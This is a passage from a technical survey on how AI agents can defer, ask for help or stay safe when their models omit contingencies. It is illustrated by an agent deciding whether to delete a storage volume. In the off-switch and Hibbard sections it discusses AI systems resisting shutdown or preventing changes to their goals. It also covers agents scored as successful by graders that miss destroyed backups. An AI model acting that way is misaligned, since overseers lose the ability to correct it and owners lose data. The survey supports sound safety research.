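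For irreversible actions, the greater weakness is that the guarantee covers only the average success rate across tasks. Suppose 2% of storage tasks involve live backups, and the agent deletes them all but handles every other task correctly. It succeeds 98% of the time, which satisfies a 95% guarantee, but still loses an average of 20 per task. A 99% guarantee would require it to handle at least half of the backup cases correctly. If only one task in a thousand involved live backups, even a 99% guarantee would allow the agent to delete them all.

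Conformal prediction can still respond to a contingency that the agent's model omits, because the people who label the calibration scenarios may know about it. If they mark "ask the owner" as the right step for backup volumes, q̂ rises with each of those scenarios in which the agent is confident about deletion, and the agent then asks for help more often everywhere. The choice "an option not listed here" helps less because it covers missing actions, while in this case deletion is listed and the agent lacks a fact about the volume.

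Newer methods try to relax the requirement that new data resemble the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) covers cases where the mix of task types changes after calibration. It proves its guarantee for a classifier that recognizes the types and gives reliable probabilities both overall and within subgroups. In a test on detecting false statements by language models, both the new method and the standard one came close to the target on average, but the standard one varied more. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) and *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which combines certified abstention with continual adaptation, also address data that has changed since calibration. Handling a changed mix of known storage tasks is much easier than handling a platform where deletion does something that no calibration task included.

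### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter wanted an agent that avoids disasters its designers can't describe. Their agent starts with a countable set of world models, which may be infinite, and gives each a prior probability. It updates these by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes models in order of probability until their total exceeds a fixed number β, and then follows the policy

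π = argmax over π of min over ν in M(β) of V(π, ν),

where M(β) is the set of models it took and V(π, ν) is the value of π if model ν is true. A higher β admits less likely models and makes the agent more cautious. The three-state version of the storage volume shows the effect, if each state is a separate model.

| β | Models the agent considers | Worst outcome of deleting | Choice |
|---:|---|---:|---|
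| 0.95 | Unused | 10 | Delete |
| 0.98 | Unused, live backups | −1,000 | Keep |
| 0.995 | All three | −1,000 | Keep |

An agent this cautious would never try anything new, so it also has a mentor. It keeps a second set of models that predict what the mentor would do. At each step it samples one world model and one mentor model, and calculates the value X of following that mentor in that world. It defers to the mentor if X is greater than its own worst-case value Y plus a random positive number Z, or if Y is zero.

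The theory measures rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. If destroying the backups earns nearly 0 and a successful deletion earns 1, keeping the volume earns about 0.99. A mentor who would delete an unused volume could therefore earn at most 0.01 more than an agent that keeps it. The agent asks for help when the mentor might earn more than it can. If Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, it asks only about one time in 200 and otherwise keeps the volume. Its safety comes mainly from pessimism, which makes it leave the volume alone.

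Over time, the agent's value becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and its probability of asking falls to zero. The agent can do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns 1 and tails earns one half. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, for any value of β.

The main safety result is about *unprecedented events*, meaning those that have never happened in the agent's history. The proof works as follows for any such event E.

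1. Take the true world model μ and build a copy, μ_E, that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward for ever.
2. As long as E hasn't happened, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their probabilities.
3. The probability of the true model rarely falls far. The chance that it ever drops to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c.
4. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E therefore stays among the models the agent considers, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero.
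5. The agent chooses another plan, or defers to the mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

The probability that the agent itself never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of the copy. If that prior is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a β of at least 0.99999999. The mentor may still cause E, so the guarantee is only as good as the mentor's own behavior.

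Of the rules here, this one protects most strongly against omitted contingencies, because nobody has to name the danger. But the model class must contain both the true world and the copy μ_E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can compute within some limit on time and memory, and they require that a program can also recognize E within a related limit.

In this theorem, an event is a set of histories of actions, observations and rewards. If a backup volume and an unused one have looked the same to the agent so far, deleting one is the same event as deleting the other. Once somebody has deleted an unused volume with that history, the event has a precedent, and the theorem no longer covers deleting the backup. It would still cover the broader event "deleting a volume before confirming what it holds", provided that had never happened.

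The agent is also impossible to build in any rich setting. It would have to update probabilities over an enormous set of models and then find the policy with the best worst case. Cohen and Hutter describe it as tractable only with a very simple model class. Their results hold in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. Because the theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, a sufficiently pessimistic agent also leaves anything new and useful for the mentor to try first.

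### Why an agent may have to keep asking

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without Bayesian updating. At each of T steps, their agent sees an input x, which describes its situation, and then either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all T steps, so regret is

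R = Π μ(xₜ, mentor's action) − Π μ(xₜ, agent's action).

If the mentor has a 0.99 chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 0.95 chance, regret is 0.04. The agent never observes these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: using the mentor's answer for x′ in situation x changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′. An action that was safe for one volume is therefore nearly as safe for a very similar one.

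Even so, they prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows. In some environments, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe, but the agent is nearly certain to cause it unless it keeps asking for help at a substantial share of steps.

The proof divides the possible inputs into many narrow sections, each with its own correct action. The agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. If there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, the inputs run from 0 to 1, and L is 1, each wrong action lowers the chance of survival by an average of only 0.000025. But an agent that has asked about almost none of the sections has to guess, and about 500,000 wrong guesses reduce its chance of surviving to around four in a million.

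An agent can avoid this problem if the mentor's policy is learnable. Plaut and colleagues assume that the policy belongs to a known class with a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, the class "delete a volume if it has been idle for at least x days" has a VC dimension of 1. With two volumes, no choice of x deletes the one with less idle time and keeps the other. The inputs must also be *σ-smooth*, meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of how hard a class is to learn, an adversary can choose the inputs freely.

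The algorithm learns to imitate the mentor from questions asked at random. Before following a proposed action, it also looks for an earlier input where the mentor gave that same answer. If none is close enough, it asks. Learning makes mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar cases makes each mistake small. Let d be the dimension of the policy class and n the number of features that describe an input. With two possible actions, the bounds are

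expected regret: O((dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T),

expected questions: O(T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) × log T + Dⁿ)),

where D is the greatest distance between any two inputs. Regret approaches zero, so the agent's total risk approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero too.

### When a mistake changes every later state

In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor face the same sequence of inputs, and the only goal is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to an agent that must also earn rewards, in a world that is never reset and where the agent's actions determine which states it can still reach.

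Their example is a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to "Heaven", with high reward for ever, and the other to "Hell", with low reward for ever. Some older definitions of regret compare the agent with a good policy in whatever state the agent has reached. An agent in Hell then has no regret, because no policy could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state:

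regret = E[Σ r(sₜᵐ, mentor's action)] − E[Σ r(sₜ, agent's action)],

where sₜᵐ is the mentor's state at step t and sₜ is the agent's. An agent in Hell loses reward at every later step while its mentor is in Heaven.

Local generalization now requires that using the mentor's answer from a similar state lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next state as using the mentor's answer for the current one. The agent asks the mentor when its state is farther than ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) from every state where the mentor gave the answer the agent is about to follow. It also asks at random to keep learning.

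The proof splits regret into two parts by considering what the mentor would earn in the agent's states. One part is the loss from being in worse states than the mentor, and the other is the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. Both shrink if the agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does. With the same assumptions about the policy class, the bounds are

regret: O(L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d × log T + 1/σ)),

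questions: O(T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ])).

Both grow more slowly than T, but only slightly when a state has many features. The table gives the powers of T for a million steps, leaving out constants, logarithms and other factors. They show how quickly the bounds weaken but don't predict how an agent would perform.

| Features | Added catastrophe risk (2024) | Questions (2024) | Lost reward per step (2025) | Questions (2025) |
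|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 | 0.10 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 0.53 | 530,000 |

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs an exact measure of distance, full knowledge of the current state and a list of policies that includes the mentor's. They suggest that an initial set of recorded data could reduce the number of questions.

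How well the method handles omitted contingencies depends on the features used to describe each state. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray whose risk jumps at 3 mm. A description that treats size as a plain number makes 3 mm and 3.1 mm look alike, so a good description has to separate them. The agent doesn't need to know that description in full, but it must be able to tell that a case is unfamiliar. If a backup volume looks the same as an unused one that the mentor told the agent to delete, the agent won't ask for help. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the mentor's answer depends on something missing from the agent's description of the state.

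### Delegating until every hypothesis agrees

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) had already derived a regret bound for worlds with *traps*, states that cause a permanent loss once the agent enters them. The agent has a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis describes both how the world works and how the mentor (Kosoy's "advisor") behaves. The agent needs no measure of similarity.

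The mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must have a probability of more than ε of taking an optimal action in any state. It can otherwise be mediocre. The agent works in intervals:

1. At the start of an interval, it samples a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks every remaining hypothesis. If the mentor would sometimes take that action according to all of them, the action is safe and the agent takes it.
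3. If the mentor would never take the action according to even one hypothesis, the agent delegates the step to the mentor.
4. It updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

Suppose the agent wants to delete a volume, and two hypotheses disagree about whether the mentor ever deletes such volumes. The agent delegates until the evidence rules out the hypothesis that the mentor never does. Disagreement about safety leads the agent to delegate however small the disputed probability is, as long as it stays above η.

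Kosoy measures regret against an optimal policy, so this agent can eventually outperform a mediocre mentor by more than Plaut and colleagues' bounds guarantee. With discount factor γ, the bound on average regret per step is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the bound on the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Lengthening the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), from 10,000 steps to 100 million cuts the regret bound to a tenth and raises the delegation bound only tenfold.

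The method's drawback is that it depends on a list of N hypotheses. Both bounds grow roughly as N^1.5, so a hundred times as many hypotheses make them about a thousand times larger. If every hypothesis omits a contingency, as the five models that agreed about the volume did, the agent would judge deletion safe and go ahead. The agent may also discard the true hypothesis by mistake, and lose a contingency it had included. The regret bound contains a term ηN to account for this.

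### Deferring because people may want something else

An agent can also have a reason to defer when it understands the world but is unsure what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the *off-switch game*, in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether it acts. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) explains that the robot's incentive to defer depends on how unsure it is about the person's utility and how rational the person is.

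If u is the action's utility to the person and switching off is worth 0, acting is worth E[u]. A rational person who knows u allows the action only when u is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(u, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[u], 0), the value of the better choice between acting and switching off, for the same reason that quasi-option value is never negative. Here the agent gets its information from the person's choice.

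Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the person wants the volume deleted. Deletion is worth 10 if the person wants it and −50 if not. The expected value of acting is then 9.4, and the expected value of deferring to a person who always chooses correctly is 9.9. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, the value of deferring falls to 9.9 − 10.4e, so deferring is better only if e is below about 0.048. If the robot is certain that the person wants the deletion, any chance that the person will choose wrongly makes acting better.

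*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a general version. The person sends the robot information about their preferences, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate their utility from it. A robot with a fully rational person never disables its off-switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot will keep the switch only if it represents its uncertainty about their utility. A robot whose model outputs a single best guess therefore has no reason to defer to such a person. Even an uncertain robot may not defer. In the example above, a robot that is 99% sure still acts alone if the person errs 10% of the time.

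Benavoli and colleagues add that people can look irrational when they are not, because someone who must choose between two options they can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that treats this inconsistency as error has less reason to defer, so they argue that people should be able to reply that the options are incomparable. An agent that asks whether to delete a volume should likewise accept "I can't tell" as an answer and treat it as a reason to wait.

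The basic argument also assumes that the person knows what the action will do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) removes this assumption by giving the person and the robot each only partial observations of the state. This is the realistic case for the volume. Crane didn't want to lose his production data, but he didn't know that the token could delete storage. If the agent had asked only whether it could delete a staging volume, he might well have agreed. Deferring to a person helps with an omitted contingency if the person knows of it or the agent passes on the observations that would let them notice it.

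For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the person's instruction *lexical priority*, so that no gain on the task can outweigh it. A designer could give the rule "get permission before deleting" the same priority. The agent would then ask even when it was certain, a case in which an agent that defers only out of uncertainty would not ask.

| Rule | What it assumes | What it does about an omitted contingency | What it costs |
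|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over listed states | The list contains every state that matters | Ignores it, and avoids harm only by luck | May never act or gather information |
| Robust decision process | Approximate knowledge of every transition probability | Ignores it, since only listed outcomes have probabilities to vary | Some average reward, and exploration beforehand |
| Conformal threshold (Ren and colleagues) | New tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, and people answer faithfully | Asks more often if labeled tasks include it, but may still fail on every rare case | Labeled data, and help in 67% of kitchen tasks |
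| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | The model class contains the true world, and the mentor is safe | Avoids causing it without naming it, if it is unprecedented and the agent's history reveals it | Intractable computation, and useful novelties left to the mentor |
| Asking in unfamiliar states (Plaut and colleagues) | A learnable mentor policy, local generalization and an exact measure of distance | Asks if it makes the state look unfamiliar | Questions that grow almost as fast as the number of steps when states have many features |
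| Delegating on disagreement (Kosoy) | Finitely many states and hypotheses, one of them true, and a mentor who avoids traps | Ignores it if every hypothesis omits it | Regret and delegations that grow quickly with the number of hypotheses |
| Off-switch deference (Benavoli and colleagues) | Uncertainty about what people want, and a person who rarely errs | Helps if the person knows of it or can recognize it | The person's time, and no protection once the agent is certain |

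## What the agent must model about itself

An agent needs a self-model when it has to judge for itself who should decide, whether waiting will help, or what it will do once it has learned more. The simplest form of deferral, asking for help whenever a case looks unfamiliar, doesn't require one. The agent only has to compare situations, without representing what it knows or predicting what it will do.

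### Four levels of self-model

| The agent represents | It can | It cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about itself | Ask or stop when a fixed rule applies | Judge whether the rule helps in this case |
| Its own competence | Hand a decision to someone more likely to get it right | Judge whether it would decide better later |
| How its world model will improve | Postpone a decision and set a date for it | Calculate what the postponement is worth |
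| What it will choose later | Compare "review, then decide" with acting now | Test its forecasts for situations it never enters |

An agent without a self-model relies on its designer's judgment that a rule such as "ask when the case is unfamiliar" works well on average. It cannot notice that it handles some familiar cases badly. If it has mistaken twenty backup volumes for unused ones, the next backup volume will look familiar, and the agent will delete it without asking.

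An agent that can estimate its own competence can hand over the cases it is likely to get wrong. It also needs to estimate the competence of the person it would ask. Suppose the agent judges correctly whether a volume is safe to delete with probability 0.98, and the volume's owner with probability 0.995. A wrong decision loses 1,000 and asking loses 3. Asking avoids an expected loss of 0.015 × 1,000 = 15, so the agent should ask. If the agent's probability were 0.993, asking would avoid an expected loss of only 2, so it should decide alone.

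An agent that postpones a decision until tomorrow, rather than handing it to someone else, must expect to know more by then. If it expects to have read the platform's documentation, it has a reason to wait and a date to return to the decision, but waiting only delays the deletion if it expects its world model to stay the same.

A better world model is worth something only if the agent uses it. The value of a review is

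Σ P(finding) × (value of what the agent does after that finding) − cost,

summed over the possible findings. The agent can't calculate this without some forecast of its later choice. In the three-state version of the storage volume, an inspection tells the agent everything it needs, but its value depends on what the agent expects to do with the result.

| What the agent expects to do after the inspection | Value of inspecting |
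|---|---:|
| Choose the best action given the result | 8.7 |
| Keep the volume whatever the result | −1 |
| Delete the volume whatever the result | −11.8 |

Keeping the volume without an inspection is worth 0, so inspecting is worthwhile only if the agent expects to act on the result.

Ordinary planning hides this forecast in the word "max". Its formula gives each later belief the value of the best available action, which amounts to predicting that the later agent will have the new information, want the same things and choose well. That prediction can fail. The finding may drop out of the agent's context before it decides, or another model may take over the task. If the agent heeds a warning with probability f, the break-even probability of an omitted contingency becomes

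q > 0.5 / (d × f × L − 0.5),

where d is the chance that the review finds the contingency and L is the loss from deleting the volume if it applies. With L = 1,000 and d = 0.5, the break-even is 0.001 for an agent that always heeds warnings and 0.002 for one that heeds half of them. Ignoring a finding is as bad as never having made it.

The agent's forecast of its own later choice can be very simple. If a designer fixes that choice with a rule such as "if the review finds anything unexplained, keep the volume", the agent has to represent only the rule and the fact that it will follow it. This is roughly the minimum self-model an agent needs to calculate the value of "review, then decide".

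### Estimating one's own competence

*Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (Valiente and Pilly, 2024) describes an agent that keeps a running estimate of how likely it is to succeed at its task. Valiente and Pilly built one version for a simulated robot arm and one for a language model.

The robot version extends Dreamer-v3, a reinforcement-learning agent that learns a world model and practices inside it. Valiente and Pilly add a small five-output network that predicts whether the arm will finish the task and, if so, in which fifth of the allotted time. Before each action, the agent imagines ten steps ahead and repeatedly adjusts its internal state to raise the predicted chance of success. It then takes the action its policy selects for the adjusted state.

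MUSE and plain Dreamer-v3 trained on ten tasks, such as opening a drawer, and then had 20 attempts at each of ten new ones, such as pulling a lever. MUSE solved seven of the new tasks and Dreamer-v3 solved none. MUSE's predictions of success or failure were right 92% of the time, compared with 39% for Dreamer-v3. But Dreamer-v3 has no self-assessment, so Valiente and Pilly counted each of its estimates of future reward above the median as a prediction of success. That is a poor rule for an agent that solved none of the new tasks, because it predicts success half the time.

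The language-model version plays ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as finding two plates and putting them in a cabinet. At each step, the model writes five possible continuations, a separate network scores each one by its estimated probability of success, and the agent takes the first action of the highest-scoring continuation. In one task, the agent had just picked up a bowl. Two continuations in which it picked up the bowl again scored 0.63 and 0.64, and one in which it went on to the sink scored 0.87.

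Valiente and Pilly compared MUSE with ReAct, which prompts a language model to reason before it acts, and Reflexion, which also has the model write down lessons after each episode. The test covered 134 new tasks, with and without five practice episodes on each.

| Agent | Success rate without practice | Success rate after practice |
|---|---:|---:|
| ReAct | 35% | 35% |
| Reflexion | 45% | 51% |
| MUSE | 84% | 90% |

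With a smaller language model, the gap was wider still, at 55% for MUSE, 9% for Reflexion and 4% for ReAct.

These results are weaker evidence for self-assessment than they look. MUSE already succeeded in 84% of episodes when its self-assessment had only a 0.66 chance of scoring a random success above a random failure, where guessing would give 0.5. Practice raised that chance to 0.93, but success rose by only six points, and Reflexion gained six points from practice with no self-assessment at all. Much of MUSE's lead probably comes from fine-tuning. Valiente and Pilly used successful episodes to fine-tune the model that chooses MUSE's actions, and they credit this with helping it outperform ReAct and Reflexion, which they describe as relying on prompts without changing the model's weights.

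MUSE also doesn't defer, because it takes the highest-scoring continuation however low the score is. A designer could add a threshold below which it hands over the task, but the score predicts success as the task's grader defines it. If the task is to delete an unused volume and the grader checks only that the volume is gone, a deletion that also destroys the backups counts as a success. An agent with a long record of such deletions will rate its competence highly.

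A self-model can also describe an agent's competence at each action. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso et al., 2020) proposes a self-model that lists each action's preconditions and expected effects. The agent marks an action as "suspect" when it starts to fail and "deprecated" after repeated failures. If a Mars rover's drive to a waypoint takes more time or energy than its self-model predicts, the rover looks for another route or learns a new description of the action. The paper allows for an incomplete list but assumes that the reports reaching the agent are correct. If a platform reports that a deletion succeeded, the agent has no reason to mark "delete volume" as suspect. Where learning from failure is unsafe, the paper recommends a controlled stop over an attempt to recover.

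### Predicting that the world model will improve

An agent can't work out in advance what a longer review would tell it, because that would mean doing the review. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the same difficulty with computing power. An agent with limited resources can't use them to simulate what it would conclude with more. His *self-modeling agent* learns the answer from its own record:

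1. For each past step i, the agent adds up the utility it has obtained since then:

   value of step i = Σ γ^(j−i) × u(j) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1)),

   where j runs from i to the present step t, u(j) is the utility at step j and γ is a discount factor. The division makes recent steps, which have a short record, comparable with older ones.
2. It pairs each past action with the value that followed.
3. It looks for a model that explains these pairs well and is also simple. This is its self-model, which it learns alongside a model of the environment.
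4. It uses the self-model to predict the value of each possible next action, and takes the action with the highest value.

With γ = 0.5, an inspection with utility 0 followed by a successful deletion with utility 1 has a value of 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67.

The agent looks only one action ahead, but each recorded value includes the results of what the agent did next. The self-model therefore implicitly predicts that the agent will keep behaving and improving as it has so far. Hibbard compares this with chess programs, whose ratings rise so regularly with search depth that a programmer can predict how strong a deeper search will be before building it. An agent could similarly learn that longer reviews lead to better decisions without knowing what the next review will find.

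An agent can learn only from consequences it has already seen. If no past deletion has destroyed a backup, or if one has but nobody has yet tried to restore that backup, the agent's record shows only that skipping the inspection before deleting saved time.

To supply some of the missing experience, Hibbard would have designers put the agent through self-improvements, damage from the environment and random actions before it chooses freely, so that it learns how each affects its results. They could also require it to review test volumes, some with planted backups, so that the record includes cases where a review was useful.

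### Who decides that the model is accurate enough

Hibbard also separates modeling from acting. A modeling agent first observes people and their surroundings without choosing any actions. It needs to see the effects of actions, so many surrogate agents act in its place. Each surrogate communicates with only one person, which keeps it from learning how society works as a whole. A separate agent acts in the world only once the model is accurate enough.

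The modeling agent has no reason to report a false model, because its implicit goal is to explain past observations and nothing it reports can change them. This protects against deliberate errors in the report, but the model can still be unintentionally incomplete.

In this design, the designers decide what counts as accurate enough, because they set how long the agent observes and how much computing power it has. An agent would have to rely on its own model to certify it, and no general test can establish from data alone whether a model is adequate. But designers can be wrong too. If they check 300 predictions about volumes and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1% for volumes like those they tested. If none of the 300 was about a backup volume, the check provides no evidence about the error rate for backups.

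The accuracy an agent needs also depends on the action. If deleting a volume gains 10 when it is safe and loses 1,000 when it is not, the agent should delete without a check only if its model misses a live backup less than about once in 100 deletions. If detaching the volume for a day gains 1 when it is safe and loses 5 when it is not, the agent can tolerate an error up to one time in six. Designers could therefore release actions in stages, starting with those the agent can most easily undo, and require a separate test before each release, rather than set a single date for moving from modeling to acting.

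An agent can't wait for a fully accurate model before acting. Hibbard points out that the universe has far more possible states than there are Planck times (a tiny unit of time used in physics) in a trillion years. Convergence to a true model is therefore "purely theoretical", and the acting agent has to keep learning.

That creates a conflict, because the agent's goals in this design depend on its world model. Improving the model changes the goals, and an agent that maximizes its present goals may try to prevent the change. If it wants to delete the volume and foresees that tomorrow's review might change its mind, it has a reason to delete it today. Hibbard's self-modeling agent is meant to avoid this by learning the value of the whole procedure, including revisions. He proves that one kind of agent would not modify its own goals, but the proof assumes the agent has enough computing power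 to evaluate every option exactly, so it doesn't cover agents that have to approximate.

### Predicting one's own later choices

AIXI, the theoretical agent that weighs a very large class of environments, calculates the best action at every future step. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which chooses only its next action this way and predicts the rest. Its self-model is a weighted set of policies that it might be following, and it updates the weights each time it acts. Its rule is

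next action = the action a with the highest Q(h, a),

where h is the history so far and Q(h, a) is the expected value of taking a and then behaving as the self-model predicts. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning may work like this too, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

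Prediction can replace planning because the self-model learns. At first, the agent does one step better than the behavior it predicts. The self-model then learns to predict these better choices, and the agent improves on them in turn. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies related agents that plan the next k actions and use the self-model to predict later ones. Under additional assumptions, such an agent converges to one that plans without limit, for any k.

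For the self-model to become accurate, its set of policies should include the one the agent actually follows. This condition, a form of realizability, is hard to meet because the agent's policy depends on the self-model, which depends on the set. Catt and colleagues assumed that a suitable set existed without constructing one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* and Meulemans and colleagues both construct one using *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about machines that can consult the same device.

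An agent can predict its own actions accurately and still choose badly. Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but Meulemans and colleagues note that this requires additional assumptions about Self-AIXI's models of the world and of itself. Without them, pessimism about its own later behavior can trap a planner with a short horizon, as in the storage volume example.

Suppose that each day the agent can keep the volume, inspect it or delete it. Its self-model contains two policies. Both keep the volume every day, but after an inspection one would act on the result, and the other would delete the volume regardless. If w is the probability of the policy that acts on the result, inspecting is worth

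8.7w − 11.8(1 − w),

which is negative if w is below about 0.58. Let w be 0.5. The agent keeps the volume, as both policies predicted, so w stays at 0.5 and the agent makes the same choice the next day. If it ever inspected the volume, it would in fact act on the result, because deleting or keeping would then be its next action and it would work out which was better. It never learns this about itself, and stays in a steady state like that of the tribe that prays before every dawn.

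A planner that works out two actions avoids this problem because it calculates the best choice after an inspection instead of predicting it. But if the review takes two steps before the decision, a two-step planner can have the same problem. A designer can remove the problem for a particular review by having the agent commit to "inspect, then delete only if the result is clean" as a single plan.

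*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) criticizes the assumptions in the original convergence proof as unjustified and suggests adding random exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε. In the long run, the agent's performance comes within a margin of optimal that depends on ε. In the example, a random inspection would show the agent that it heeds the result. But a random deletion is just as likely, so the agent has an even chance of deleting the volume before it learns anything about itself. An agent should confine such experiments to actions it can undo.

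Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues propose have joint beliefs, so they treat their own actions as evidence about the world. This is useful when an agent meets a copy of itself, because its own choice to cooperate is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. It could be dangerous when the agent is deciding whether to delete something. Suppose 90% of volumes are unused, but 99% of those the agent has deleted were unused, because it used to inspect them first. If its records leave out the inspections, the agent will take its own choice to delete a volume as evidence that the volume is unused. This raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 and the value of deleting from 4 to 9.4. Inspecting is worth only 8, so the agent deletes the volume without inspecting it.

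### A self-model can be incomplete too

An agent inside its world generally can't hold a full model of itself. *Embedded Agency* explains that a self-model with every detail would be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room for everything else the agent knows. One reader objected that a fractal contains exact miniature copies of itself, but another replied that this works only for infinite sets, and real computers have finite memory. A program can contain its own source code in a short form, but it may have to run the code to find out what it will do.

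An agent's certainty about its own behavior also causes problems. If the agent is certain that it will delete the volume, it gives "I review first" a probability of zero. It would then have to divide by zero to calculate what would follow from a review using the usual rule for conditional probability.

*Embedded Agency* describes a failure called the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it searches for proofs about what each choice would pay. If it can prove that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5. If it proved that taking the $5 pays $5 and taking the $10 pays nothing, it would therefore take the $5. The statement it proved would then be true, because in logic anything follows from a false condition such as "the agent takes the $10". This reasoning is circular, but Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, makes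 it a valid proof. An agent that searches for long enough will find that proof and take the $5.

Real agents rarely choose by searching for proofs, but they can still undervalue an option because they expect not to choose it. An agent therefore needs to forecast its later choices while leaving the present one open. Meulemans and colleagues require the agent's model to give every possible history some positive probability, which keeps the effects of every action well defined. The agent can meet this requirement by including the hypothesis that the universe is completely random.

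Most gaps in a self-model are more ordinary. An agent may know that it hasn't read the documentation but not know that its inspection tool reports backup volumes as unused, or that its context drops older messages. Its estimates of its competence and of f will then be too high, and introspection won't correct them. A log that somebody else keeps can help. If the log shows that the agent acted on 12 of its last 20 warnings, f is about 0.6, whatever the agent predicts about itself. Experiments are needed to find out how well language models know their own abilities.

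### Commitments made before awareness grew

An agent doesn't have to forecast a later choice if it can commit to one now, but it may commit before it has thought of something important. An *updateless* agent chooses a policy from the point of view of some earlier time and follows it even when later evidence makes another action look better. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* is about what such an agent should do when it becomes aware of a possibility it had not considered.

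In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each either dares or swerves. Alice's opponent moves first but can predict what she will do. If he expects her to swerve when he dares, he dares, and she loses 1. If he expects her to dare whatever he does, he swerves, and she loses nothing. Alice therefore commits to daring. She hasn't thought of opponents who dare no matter what, and against one of these her policy leads to a crash in which she loses 10. When her opponent dares, she realizes that he might be such an opponent.

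If Alice is *closed-mindedly* updateless, she ignores the discovery and dares. If she is *open-mindedly* updateless, she asks what probability she should have given to such opponents at the outset, and switches to the policy that would have been best then, among those that fit what she has already done. If that probability is c, daring is worth −10c and swerving −1, so she swerves if c is above 0.1.

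An opponent can exploit the agent's open-mindedness. Even an opponent who would otherwise have swerved dares in order to give the agent the idea, and the agent swerves and loses 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk also defines a compromise, in which the agent returns to its old policy whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable. The Center prefers the exploitable version because the compromise can leave an agent following a policy it now considers wrong.

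The following example is a good argument for letting an agent cancel a planned deletion. Suppose an agent has committed to delete a volume on Friday unless the owner objects, and on Thursday it realizes that the volume might hold backups. A closed-minded agent would delete the volume anyway. An open-minded agent would ask what it should have committed to, and would inspect the volume before deleting it. If somebody mentioned backups only to waste the agent's time, the open-minded agent's payoff falls by 1.

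The same openness is dangerous when the commitment is to a safeguard. Suppose the agent has committed never to delete a volume without the owner's consent. It then receives a message about an emergency it had never considered, in which only immediate deletion will help. If it revises this commitment as readily as the other, the sender can talk it into a loss of 1,000. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognizes that an open-minded agent may sometimes want to bind itself, for instance if it thinks staying open could lead it to beliefs it doesn't now endorse. A new possibility should therefore be enough to stop a planned deletion but not to cancel a planned check. Someone could still stall the agent by inventing one danger after another, so it should hand over the decision when its review budget runs out.

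### An agent that treats itself as unfinished

A commitment to ask for consent covers only the actions that somebody thought to include, so some researchers have looked for a more general attitude. A *corrigible* agent doesn't interfere when people try to correct it, switch it off or repair mistakes in its design. Most goals give an agent a reason to interfere, because a changed agent is less likely to achieve its original goal.

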